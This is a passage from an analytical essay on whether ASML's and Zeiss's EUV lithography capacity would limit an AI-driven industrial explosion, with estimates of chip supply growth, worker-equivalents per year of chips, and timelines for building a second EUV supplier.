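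Output that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles every 2.6 years. The machines are also getting faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that 30 per cent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Part of this gain happens only once, because ASML is selling the last of an older, slower model in 2026. ASML expects the speed of its low-NA machines to rise from 230 wafers an hour in 2026 to 330 in 2031, or about 7.5 per cent a year. With 30 per cent more machines each year, this would double the capacity of a year's shipments about every two years.

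Chip output depends on the total number of machines in use, though, and that number grows more slowly than shipments. Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026. If the true figure was 275, ASML's plans would increase the total by about a quarter a year until 2028, a rate that would double it in roughly three years. Upgrades also let a fab get more wafers from the same machine, and ASML (2026) says that many of them are now mostly software, so a fab can install one with little lost time.

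### From packaging to power to chips

ASML was not the tightest constraint in the early years of the boom. Patel's interviewer recalled that the tightest constraint had been CoWoS packaging a couple of years before the interview, and power in 2025. Patel thought it had moved to processor wafers and memory by 2026, and he expected it to reach ASML's EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

| Period | Tightest input | Time needed to add capacity |
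|---|---|---|
| About 2023–24 | CoWoS packaging | Shorter than for a fab |
| 2025 | Power and data centres | Under a year for a data centre |
| 2026 | Processor wafers and memory | Two to three years for a fab |
| 2028–29 (forecast) | EUV machines | Longer still, through several layers of suppliers |

The order of the shortages follows from how long each kind of capacity takes to build. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Shortages of both eased once firms had put up the buildings, leaving inputs with longer lead times as the limit. Packaging was still tight in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity, but it had grown quickly enough that another input ran out first.

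The supply of AI chips also grew because factories switched from making phone and PC chips to making AI chips. Patel thinks this source of growth is nearly exhausted, because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His view is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that AI took only about 12 per cent of advanced processor dies in 2025. Contracts may explain part of the difference, since an AI company can outbid phone makers for future wafers but cannot easily take wafers that TSMC has already promised to another customer. Patel infers from supply-chain data that Google asked TSMC for more wafers around the end of 2025 and learned that it could have perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026.

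Memory makers told ASML that they had sold all their 2026 output and expected shortages to continue after that. A wafer turned into HBM stores only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, so each extra bit of HBM displaces three to four bits of memory for PCs and phones. Using ordinary memory in AI processors would avoid this loss, but the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Patel calculates that a stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory attached to the same length of chip edge moves 0.06 to 0.13.

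Memory makers have responded to high prices by investing heavily in new capacity. ASML expects its sales of machines to memory makers to rise by more than 75 per cent in 2026, compared with about 25 per cent for makers of advanced processors. Most of the new memory plants will open in phases over several years.

The smaller suppliers are expanding at very different rates. Ajinomoto plans to make 50 per cent more packaging film by 2030, which is about 8 per cent a year from 2025, a doubling time of more than eight years. Nittobo is tripling its capacity for glass cloth after a shortage and a sharp rise in prices. Both materials are cheap and have one dominant maker, so the difference in growth probably has more to do with when each company felt the shortage than with how hard its product is to make. Buyers of large gas turbines and transformers deal with the wait by ordering early. For example,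 part of Google's capital spending in 2026 went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI has estimated how lead time grows with the size of a project. It measures lead time from the decision to invest until an AI company can deploy a model on the new computers.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
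| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Between the table's first and last rows, investment grows ten-thousandfold and the wait grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. A later passage in the same article implies eight months instead and states that the true figure could be four. Assuming each tenfold increase adds a year, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2035 rather than 2030.

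Investors have been bolder than the calculation assumes. It has them wait for the returns on one step of expansion before paying for the next. According to Patel, OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts (GW) of computing at the end of 2025 and will have about 10 GW at the end of 2027. That is growth of 2.2-fold a year, the same rate from which Epoch AI expected a slowdown. The slowdown may still come, because the 2027 figure is a forecast and one company can grow by taking a larger share of the chips. But deposits for turbines and early orders for lithography machines show that buyers will start several steps at once if they are confident enough.

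The wait also would not have to keep growing in an industrial explosion. It gets longer in the table because larger projects run into new kinds of constraint. Once an economy is building fabs from scratch, ten times as much computing requires ten times as many fabs, which crews can build in parallel. The wait would grow further only if a supplier to the fabs had to build new plants of its own first, as ASML is now doing in Eindhoven.

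Even a constant wait slows growth. By the equation given earlier for a recurring wait, an economy that would otherwise double every year would double every 2.0 years if all its new capital took two years to come into use, and every 2.9 years if it took four and a half. Fabs would be only a small part of that capital, so these figures overstate how much fabs alone would slow growth, unless the rest of the economy cannot expand without new chips.

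### Physical limits and fear of overbuilding

ASML is slow partly because EUV machines are hard to make and deliver. Each machine contains about 18 of Zeiss's layered mirrors, and a flaw in any layer spoils the mirror. Building sixty machines a year takes about a thousand mirrors, too few for mass production. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on these optics, all of them highly specialised. ASML tests each finished machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many loads, then reassembles and retests it, which takes months.

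Patel also blames caution among chip suppliers. They have lived through many booms and busts, and few expect as much from AI as the AI companies do. He says Nvidia prepares to make slightly fewer chips than those companies need, and some firms further up the chain prepare for only half. In his view, Zeiss sees growth from 60 machines a year to 100 as a large expansion, while AI companies would need a couple of hundred.

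The 2026 record supports him on this. Fouquet told analysts that ASML could reach 110 low-NA machines a year in its existing clean rooms by using their space better. When one analyst asked whether 85 was the most ASML could make in 2027, Dassen described that number as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its suppliers. ASML had also started 2026 slowly on immersion DUV because it had expected much lower demand. It then had to speed up again and still expected to match the previous year's output, which a company working at its physical limit could not have done. Patel's own forecast was also too cautious. He thought ASML would make only slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030 even if it expanded very aggressively, but four months later ASML was studying 110 for 2028.

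By October, customers wanted more machines in 2027 and 2028 than ASML planned to make, and any large addition beyond 110 would probably need new buildings and more trained people. When construction and training take years, a forecast that is too low leads to a physical shortage a few years later. Production figures alone then make it hard to tell whether a supplier could not expand or had decided not to.

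Prices did little to correct the forecasts. An EUV machine costs $300–400 million, and Patel says ASML has never raised the price by more than it improved the machine. By his figures, the machines needed to make 1 GW of AI chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses those chips costs about $50 billion. ASML could charge far more, and if it had, Zeiss and other suppliers would have learned sooner how scarce the machines were. Dassen said in July that strong demand gave ASML more freedom on pricing, but that long order times would delay the effect.

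Long contracts have had a larger effect, because chipmakers now have multi-year agreements with their own customers and can safely order machines further ahead. ASML had almost all its EUV orders for 2027 by July, and its expansion plans allowed for Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is building in Texas, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. ASML also began preparing for 110 machines before it had orders for all of them.

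In an industrial explosion, suppliers would have much less reason to fear overbuilding, since they would see demand double every year. The 30 per cent is therefore probably below what ASML could manage with several years' notice and firm orders, though it is unclear how far below. The fastest growth since 2023 is the rise from 48 machines in 2025 to about 65 in 2026, an increase of just over a third, which ASML achieved with its existing clean rooms.

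### From EUV machines to worker-equivalents

Patel calculated how many EUV machines it takes to supply a data centre, using Nvidia's Rubin processors as the example. An *exposure* here is one pass of a whole wafer through an EUV machine.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometre processor wafers for 1 GW of data centre | 55,000 |
| EUV exposures per processor wafer | 20 |
| Exposures for these wafers | 1.1 million |
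| Exposures including 6,000 other processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers | about 2 million |
| Exposures one machine makes in a year, at 75 an hour for 90% of the time | about 590,000 |
| Machines needed to make 1 GW of chips a year | about 3.5 |

He expected about 700 machines to be in use by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make 200 GW of new AI chips a year. On his assumptions this is a maximum, because phones, PCs and other products would take some of the machines' time. ASML's later plans raise that maximum slightly. If output reached 110 machines in 2028 and kept growing by 30 per cent a year, the total in 2030 would be about 860 machines, enough for nearly 250 GW.

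The speed of the machines is more uncertain than their number. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is only a third of ASML's rating of 230 for its current model. He ignored speed improvements for simplicity, and the machines in use include slower, older ones. But manufacturers' ratings usually assume favourable conditions, and difficult layers need longer exposures. If every machine averaged 230 wafers an hour, the same 700 could make about 600 GW of chips a year, so 200 GW is a maximum only if Patel is right about speed.

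The compute assumptions in *The AI Industrial Explosion* turn this into labour. One server does the work of about 130 people, and if it draws 12 kilowatts, 200 GW would power about 17 million servers. One year's chips would therefore provide

(200,000,000 kW / 12 kW) × 130 ≈ 2.2 billion worker-equivalents.

The last column of the next table shows how many robots the same chips could control if each robot ran continuously and needed as much computing power as one human brain (1 PFLOP/s in Binder's central estimate).

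| Computing needed, relative to Binder's figure | Worker-equivalents from one year's chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 billion | 500 million |
| 10 | 220 million | 50 million |
| 100 | 22 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 2.2 million | 500,000 |

The top row is more than half of the world's workforce, added in a single year. The bottom row is about the workforce of a small country. The amount of computing a worker needs is far more uncertain than any estimate of ASML's future output. A factor of 1,000 is probably beyond the range of the brain estimate that Binder uses, but an AI system could easily be less efficient than a brain. The wafers are also for Rubin processors, while the server figures probably describe older ones that do less work per watt. Correcting this mismatch would raise all the totals.

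In Binder's model of the changeover, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. If it doubled from 10 million to 20 million in a year when the chip industry could make 200 GW of chips, the industry could supply 50 times the computing the new robots needed, using Binder's figure for computing per robot. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the industry could still supply five times the total needed. If each needed a hundred times as much, it could supply only half, and chip production would limit the growth in robots.

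Suppose the need for chips then doubled every year while supply grew by 30 per cent a year. The ratio of supply to need would fall by a factor of 1.54 (2/1.3) each year, so a 50-fold surplus would last about nine years and a fivefold surplus less than four. These are overestimates, because AI doing office work, engineering and research would compete with the robots for chips from the start.

### Getting more work from each chip

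Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given task needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed for an AI worker would fall from 1,000 times Binder's figure to his figure in just under four years.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders have usually overestimated the computing used to train them. This supports the view that better algorithms can produce much of the progress that people had credited to more chips.

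The work AI can do could keep pace with an economy that doubled every year even if algorithmic progress slowed well below sixfold a year. If ASML never sped up and chip supply grew by 30 per cent a year, the work done per chip would have to grow by about 54 per cent a year, because 1.3 × 1.54 ≈ 2. If chip supply grew by 90 per cent a year, a gain of about 5 per cent in work per chip would be enough.

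It is unknown how long such gains could last. A sixfold yearly gain would compound to a factor of 60 million over ten years, and it is hard to believe that any task has that much waste to remove. A yearly gain of 54 per cent would compound to a factor of 75, which is much easier to imagine. An economy full of AI workers would also depend mostly on how efficiently models run, rather than how efficiently they are trained. There is some evidence that running them has become more efficient too. Patel says GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and far cheaper to run, so the same H100 processor can produce more and better output.

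Demand for chips has not fallen as a result. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and Patel has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, even though the processor is several years old. Better models made each chip more valuable, and buyers wanted more chips. In an industrial explosion, part of every efficiency gain would also go toward having AI do more rather than using fewer chips. A chip shortage could also slow progress on algorithms, because AI research depends on computing, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for that research.

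Better hardware design can also get more computing from the same lithography machines. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations of processors are made with about the same manufacturing process, but Patel estimates that Blackwell performs about twenty times better when running certain large models at a given speed. Most of this gain comes from faster connections between chips and from processing more data within each package. He used the comparison to argue against going back to older fabs that do not need EUV. Running a model on newly designed 7-nanometre chips would take more of them, and moving data between chips is slow. But the comparison also shows how much engineers can gain without a finer process. Patel accepts that some of these improvements would carry over to older fabs, and that AI companies might use those fabs if computing became valuable enough.

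High-NA machines could also reduce the work per wafer. Chipmakers have reported that one high-NA exposure can replace three low-NA ones, and that some layers would need about 10 process steps instead of 100. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to announce that it was using high-NA machines for chips on sale. These machines also come from ASML and need optics from Zeiss, so they would make EUV capacity go further without reducing dependence on either firm.

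## Estimates of the time needed to build a second source

Chipmakers will depend on ASML and Zeiss until someone else can make EUV machines. How long that takes depends mostly on what the newcomer starts with. "Rebuilding" can mean four different tasks, and the slowest takes nearly a hundred times as long as the fastest.

| Task | What the builders start with | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a plant | Staff, designs and most of the machines | Renesas after the 2011 earthquake | About 3 months to restart |
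| Copying it with the owner's help | Staff and designs | TSMC's first fab in Arizona | About 4½ years from announcement to production |
| Copying it without help | Published science, second-hand parts, some former employees | China's EUV programme | About 6 years to a prototype that has made no chips |
| Inventing a substitute | Laboratory research | ASML's EUV machines | 23 years to volume production of 5-nanometre chips |

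A fire at Zeiss could lead to any of the first three, depending on how many of its special machines and experienced staff survived. If most of the staff died, their successors would be in much the same position as China's engineers.

### Copying a fab with the owner's help

Chipmakers regularly build new fabs to run a process they already know, so there is plenty of evidence on how long this takes. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. That figure excludes permits and planning. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, includes both and gives 19 months for Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures for the United States and Europe.

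| Region | Construction start to production, average 1990–2020 (months) | Permits and design to completion, Exyte (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | – |
| South Korea | 20 | – |
| Taiwan | 21 | 19 |
| Europe (first column includes the Middle East) | 23 | 34 |
| China | 23 | – |
| United States (first column: the Americas) | 24 | 38 |
| South-East Asia | 26 | – |

The two columns measure slightly different things, because Exyte's figure for Taiwan ends when the builder hands over the fab, before production starts. But in both, Taiwan builds faster than the United States, and the gap has grown. VerWey found that American fabs took 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

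Fabs in different countries use much the same machines, so physical limits cannot be why one takes twice as long to build as another. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who do not work around the clock. A large fab has about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies, according to Semiconductor Digest. Robots could presumably make many of these connections at night, and in many parts of the building at once.

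After a fab is built, its operator still has to learn to make good chips in it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two to bring up to full production, as SemiWiki reported. The total is three to five years for a company repeating work it has already done.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* says the fab took around five years from groundbreaking, but that figure is closer to the time since the announcement. The article attributes the long build to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. TSMC now hopes to build each further American fab in about two years.

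TSMC's second Arizona fab should show how long the steps after construction take when the owner knows the process well. TSMC planned to start moving machines in during the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It is aiming for volume production of 3-nanometre chips, which it already makes in Taiwan, in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). That leaves roughly a year for installation and tuning.

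### How long EUV took to invent

Commercial work on EUV began in 1997, when a group of American chipmakers formed a research consortium called EUV LLC. ASML joined two years later. It had a working prototype in 2001, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives the later dates. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5-nanometre chips in 2020.

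ASML spent 18 years turning a working EUV machine into one that chipmakers could use profitably. Engineers spent some of that time on approaches they later abandoned, such as making the light with liquid xenon instead of tin droplets. ASML also needed outside money, which Intel, TSMC and Samsung supplied by buying shares. Canon and Nikon both tried to develop EUV, but neither produced a commercial machine.

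Much of the delay was commercial. ASML's suppliers could not be sure that EUV would ever be profitable, and the early market was mainly phone chips. During an industrial explosion, buyers would fund every promising approach at once, so inventing a substitute would probably take less than 23 years. But more money would not have removed the need to build each version, run wafers through it and find out what broke.

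### China's attempt without help

China is trying to repeat this work against the wishes of ASML and the US and Dutch governments. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV exports in 2018, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2022 the United States extended its controls to older DUV machines. ASML also forbids its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

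In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret Chinese government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

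The engineers have had outside help. The team includes former ASML staff, hired with signing bonuses of $420,000 or more, and people familiar with the project told Reuters that the machine would have been nearly impossible to copy without these hires. The machine contains parts bought second-hand, some from old ASML machines and some from ASML's suppliers. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera records each desk.

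Optics are the main obstacle to building a second source. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make, and the effects of small flaws compound because the light hits several mirrors in turn. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an engineer at the software firm Synopsys as saying that each of a machine's six mirrors absorbs roughly 40 per cent of the light. On those figures, about 4.7 per cent of the light would reach the wafer (0.6⁶). If a second supplier's mirrors absorbed 45 per cent instead, 2.8 per cent would reach it, and the machine would print wafers about 40 per cent more slowly.

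Reports since then show some progress but no breakthrough. In September 2026, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still described a prototype that had not made a working chip. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported an output of 15 watts and said that mass production was three to five years away. ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suggested that such announcements partly serve to attract funding and to argue that export controls don't work.

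AI Futures Project made the most explicit forecast, using ASML's history in two ways. The first matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometre production. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The second assumes China will need the same 23 years as ASML, starting from either 2015, when it made EUV a national goal, or 2021, when serious development began. That gives 2038 to 2044. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within ten years, according to TrendForce.

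The Chinese project's own target of 2028 or 2030 is for a first working chip, while these forecasts are for machines that fabs can use in volume, so the dates are compatible. The forecasts rest on a single precedent, ASML. China can avoid ASML's failed approaches and has a ready market, but its suppliers have less experience. For example, Chinese firms make less than 1 per cent of the photoresists used even with older DUV light. AI Futures Project also lists the effect of AI on this research among its largest uncertainties.

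China has got further with immersion DUV. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making the machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compared the company's rate of five machines a year with ASML's 130. The company plans to make about 20 in 2027. If output then doubled every year, it would match ASML's current figure around 2030.

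China's machines would still be worse than ASML's. Tom's Hardware likens China's best DUV model to one ASML designed in 2008, and says chips below 10 nanometres would need redesigned machines and several more years. China already sells 7-nanometre chips, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Chinese fabs made them on ASML machines bought before the controls took effect.

### Wartime rubber

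The encouraging precedents come from the Second World War. In early 1942, Japan's conquest of South-East Asia cut the United States off from about 90 per cent of its natural rubber. American factories made roughly 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, 22,000 in 1942, about 230,000 in 1943 and more than 750,000 in 1944. Output doubled about every five months between 1942 and 1944. By 1944 it exceeded the amount of rubber the country had used in a typical year before the war.

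The American synthetic rubber programme used a material that already existed. German chemists had developed the main type, which combines butadiene and styrene, more than ten years before the programme, and German factories had been making it since the late 1930s. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patent rights, although its German partner had kept back much of the practical knowledge. American tyre companies had made small amounts of synthetic rubber, and chemical companies already made styrene. The government paid for about fifty plants and built many of them at the same time, while the companies shared their patents and results.

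This is a good precedent for packaging film or low-expansion glass cloth, because competitors know roughly how to make them and the main obstacles are finding the right recipe and building enough plants. It is a much weaker precedent for EUV machines, where a slightly inferior mirror may be useless. Rubber plants used ordinary chemical equipment, and a slightly inferior batch still made a usable tyre.

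The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is closer in difficulty. To enrich uranium, its engineers needed a barrier full of microscopic holes that nobody yet knew how to make in quantity. They began building the enormous K-25 plant in 1943 anyway, changed the barrier's design during construction, and had the plant running in early 1945. A company rushing to build a second source could likewise build mirror factories before it had learned to make the mirrors. The buildings might be wasted, but they would cost little compared with a year's delay to the world's chip supply.

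Having the designs does not always make copying quick. The United States tested a bomb less than three years after the Manhattan Project began in 1942. The Soviet Union had detailed stolen information but took four years from the start of its full-scale effort in August 1945. A uranium shortage and a ruined economy held it back more than a lack of knowledge did.

People also mostly remember the wartime programmes that worked. During the same rubber emergency, the US government planted thousands of acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. It produced little more than a thousand tons of rubber by the end of the war, because the shrubs take several years to mature and extra labour could not make them grow faster.

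### Steps that AI cannot skip

Chipmaking also has slow steps of this kind. Coleman, the Samsung engineer whose growth forecast came up earlier, lists them in *John Coleman's Shortform* and describes the job as building AI models for the fab's manufacturing operations.

The main obstacle on the list is the months that each wafer spends in the fab. Engineers have to run real wafers, find the defects, change the settings and try again, so each round takes months. Thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, and some faults appear only at full production volume. New equipment also needs weeks or months of *burn-in* (running it until early failures show up), and concrete needs about a month to reach full strength.

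Lithography machines add their own delays. ASML takes four to five months to assemble one, or seven to nine including installation at the fab, and its suppliers need time to grind the optics. The engineer thinks AI could cut three to six months from fab construction by planning it better, but could not speed up the physical work.

The forecast that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18 per cent a year instead of 14 is the existing rate multiplied by 1.2 to 1.3. The multiplier is one engineer's judgement for the next two to three years, not calculated from the slow steps. The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident about the bottlenecks and much less confident about the final figure. The analysis also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. Only the yearly figure is plausible, since ASML expects to ship about 65 in 2026.

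*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that chipmakers have for decades used better chips to design and make better chips. Their industry has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth has not kept accelerating. The essay also acknowledges that AI could be better than earlier chips at replacing labour, and an industrial explosion depends on that difference.

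### More production lines and more experiments

A slow step sets a minimum time for each machine or wafer, but a company can work on many at once. If an EUV machine takes nine months to assemble and install, a company that doubled its output every year would have to start about 1.7 machines for every one it finished (2 to the power of 9/12). The unfinished machines tie up money and parts but don't stop growth.

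Learning is harder to do in parallel because each round of experiments depends on the last. Suppose a fault lies in one of 500 steps, and each test wafer takes three months and shows whether the fault comes before or after a chosen point.

| Test wafers per round | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 months |
| 9 | 3 | 9 months |
| 99 | 2 | 6 months |
| 499 | 1 | 3 months |

The first eight extra wafers shorten the search by a year and a half, and the next ninety shorten it by only three more months. However many wafers the fab runs, it cannot find the fault in less than three months unless each wafer moves through the process faster. Some speedup is possible because wafers spend much of their time waiting for a free machine, and engineers can often test part of a process without running all of it. Real faults are also more complicated than this one because several can occur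 together.

Even a rough simulation could save a round of test wafers if it ruled out most of the bad settings. The engineer doubts that software could ever predict a fab's yield, because sensors miss some of the relevant signals and nobody can simulate a defect that nobody has seen. This is a good reason to keep running test wafers, but a weaker objection to using simulation to choose which ones to run. Semiconductor Engineering reports that fabs already use machine learning to look for patterns among more than a thousand lithography settings. AI Futures Project expects better simulation, automated laboratories and AI researchers to speed up lithography research, but it does not estimate by how much.

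### Older chips and other ways of patterning

If a second EUV supplier would take too long to build, chipmakers could rely more on repeated DUV exposures, though this costs more. TSMC made 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV in 2018, and HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that SMIC has printed some very fine features this way.

Fabs can also mix EUV and DUV, and they already use EUV only for the most demanding layers. Patel counts about 20 EUV exposures for a 3-nanometre processor wafer. If a fab could move five of these to DUV, the same EUV machines would handle a third more wafers. Assuming it takes four DUV exposures to replace each EUV exposure, every wafer would need 20 more passes through a DUV machine and would spend longer in the fab.

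This would help if EUV machines were scarce, but much less if ASML or Zeiss stopped production altogether, because DUV machines come from them too. Nikon, which still makes immersion machines, is a second source, but AI Futures Project puts its share at only 1.3 per cent in 2024. Nikon would have to double its output a little over six times to replace ASML.

Several groups are developing other ways to print fine patterns, many of which would replace only the light source. The American company xLight wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator and feed it into ASML's machines. Tsinghua University in Beijing is developing a different accelerator for the same purpose, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on lasers that could be five to ten times more efficient. All three approaches would still need mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

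Nanoimprint lithography presses a pattern into the resist like a stamp, so it needs no projection mirrors, and some companies are exploring it for particular layers. Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build an X-ray machine. AI Futures Project very much doubts that the X-ray machine or any of the new light sources will soon lead to a commercial system. That seems right for the next few years if development proceeds at human speed, since ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype to chips on sale.

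### A timeline for a second EUV supplier

The next two tables give a rough timeline that separates the work labour can shorten from the work it cannot. Every figure is an assumption, chosen to fit the evidence above where there is any. "With help" means that ASML and Zeiss share their designs and lend experienced staff. The times run until a first machine is proven in a fab.

| Step (months) | With help, today's workforce | With help, AI and robots | Without help, today's workforce | Without help, AI and robots |
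|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the design | 12 | 2 | 48 | 12 |
| Building factories and special tools | 24 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Getting the mirrors right | 24 | 8 | 72 | 24 |
| Assembling and testing a machine | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Installing it and proving it on wafers | 13 | 6 | 40 | 14 |
| Total | 78 | 29 | 189 | 63 |

More labour mainly shortens the first two steps, and the other three depend more on physical processes and repeated trials. With today's workforce, each trial batch of mirrors takes six months, and a newcomer needs four batches with help or twelve without. Installation at the fab takes four months, followed by three wafer trials with help or twelve without, each lasting three months. The columns for AI and robots assume that better experiments and simulation halve the number of trials. They also assume that each mirror batch takes four months, each wafer trial two months and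 installation two months.

If the engineer is right about wafers and simulation, labour might become abundant without this faster learning. The next table therefore adds a case in which only the first two steps speed up.

| Years to a proven machine | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Today's workforce | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| More labour, but no faster learning | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| More labour and faster learning | 2.4 | 5.3 |

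The figure of 15.8 years is slightly optimistic compared with real programmes. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on sale. China's effort will have taken 18 to 20 years if it began in 2019 and reaches volume production between 2037 and 2039.

Help from the existing suppliers saves more time than extra labour. A newcomer with ASML's and Zeiss's support but only today's workforce would finish five years before one with unlimited labour and no support, unless AI also sped up learning. A government worried about losing Zeiss could therefore gain a lot by having a second group of engineers trained there beforehand and keeping copies of the designs and process records elsewhere.

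The table also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one is finished. If trainees could practise on Zeiss's own equipment while robots built the new factories, the shortest case would fall from 29 months to about 21. Without Zeiss's help, engineers would have nowhere to practise until they had built the special tools.

A supplier with one proven machine would still be far from replacing ASML. If it made five machines in its first year and doubled its output every year after that, it would need nearly four more years to reach 65 a year. It could get there much sooner by building ten production lines before the first machine had passed its tests, but it might then have to rebuild all ten. The Americans took the same kind of risk with K-25.

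If supply has not been disrupted and the aim is only to build more machines, ASML and Zeiss could do it fastest, because they already have the designs and the staff and could skip the first step and most of the trials. The first robots and AI engineers to work on EUV would therefore probably go to them, which would raise output quickly but leave the world with the same two suppliers.

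## What forecasts of takeoff speed assume about hardware

The estimates above for a second EUV supplier range from 2.4 years to almost 16. How much that delay matters depends on how fast takeoff is. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides forecasters into two camps. One camp, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects AI to automate AI research and cause an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months. The other, mostly economists, expects chips, robots and industry to speed up gradually over 5 to 20 years. A second supplier would come too late for the fast takeoff but could arrive partway through the slow one.

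### Three feedback loops

AI could improve its own software, with a lag of about three months; improve chip technology, with a lag of many months; or build more chip plants, with a lag of several years. Davidson and colleagues estimate whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work in these feedback loops. Progress keeps accelerating if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. They also estimate how far *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, could grow before reaching physical limits. The last column of the table adds what each combination of loops needs from chip suppliers.

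| Loops running | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Needed from chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Nothing new |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | Better chips from existing fabs |
| All three | About 90% | 10²³-fold | New fabs and every machine in them |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. The combination they are most confident about is also the one most exposed to chokepoints. They argue for it on the grounds that twice as many robots can build twice as many things, "ignoring resource constraints". But twice as many robots cannot equip twice as many fabs unless ASML's output doubles too. The 90 per cent estimate therefore holds only if robots can expand the sole suppliers as easily as everything else. If they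 can't, chip production grows only as fast as the slowest essential supplier, and only better chips or software can make up the difference.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues name "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines" as a part of the loop with an especially long lag. They still doubt that the slowest parts would determine the overall pace. They expect AI to automate the faster parts first and then use the resulting progress to shorten the longer lags. They also think the slow parts often contribute little to progress. Their examples of this come from software and chip technology, not from chip production, where a fab needs its lithography machines however little those machines contribute to progress elsewhere.

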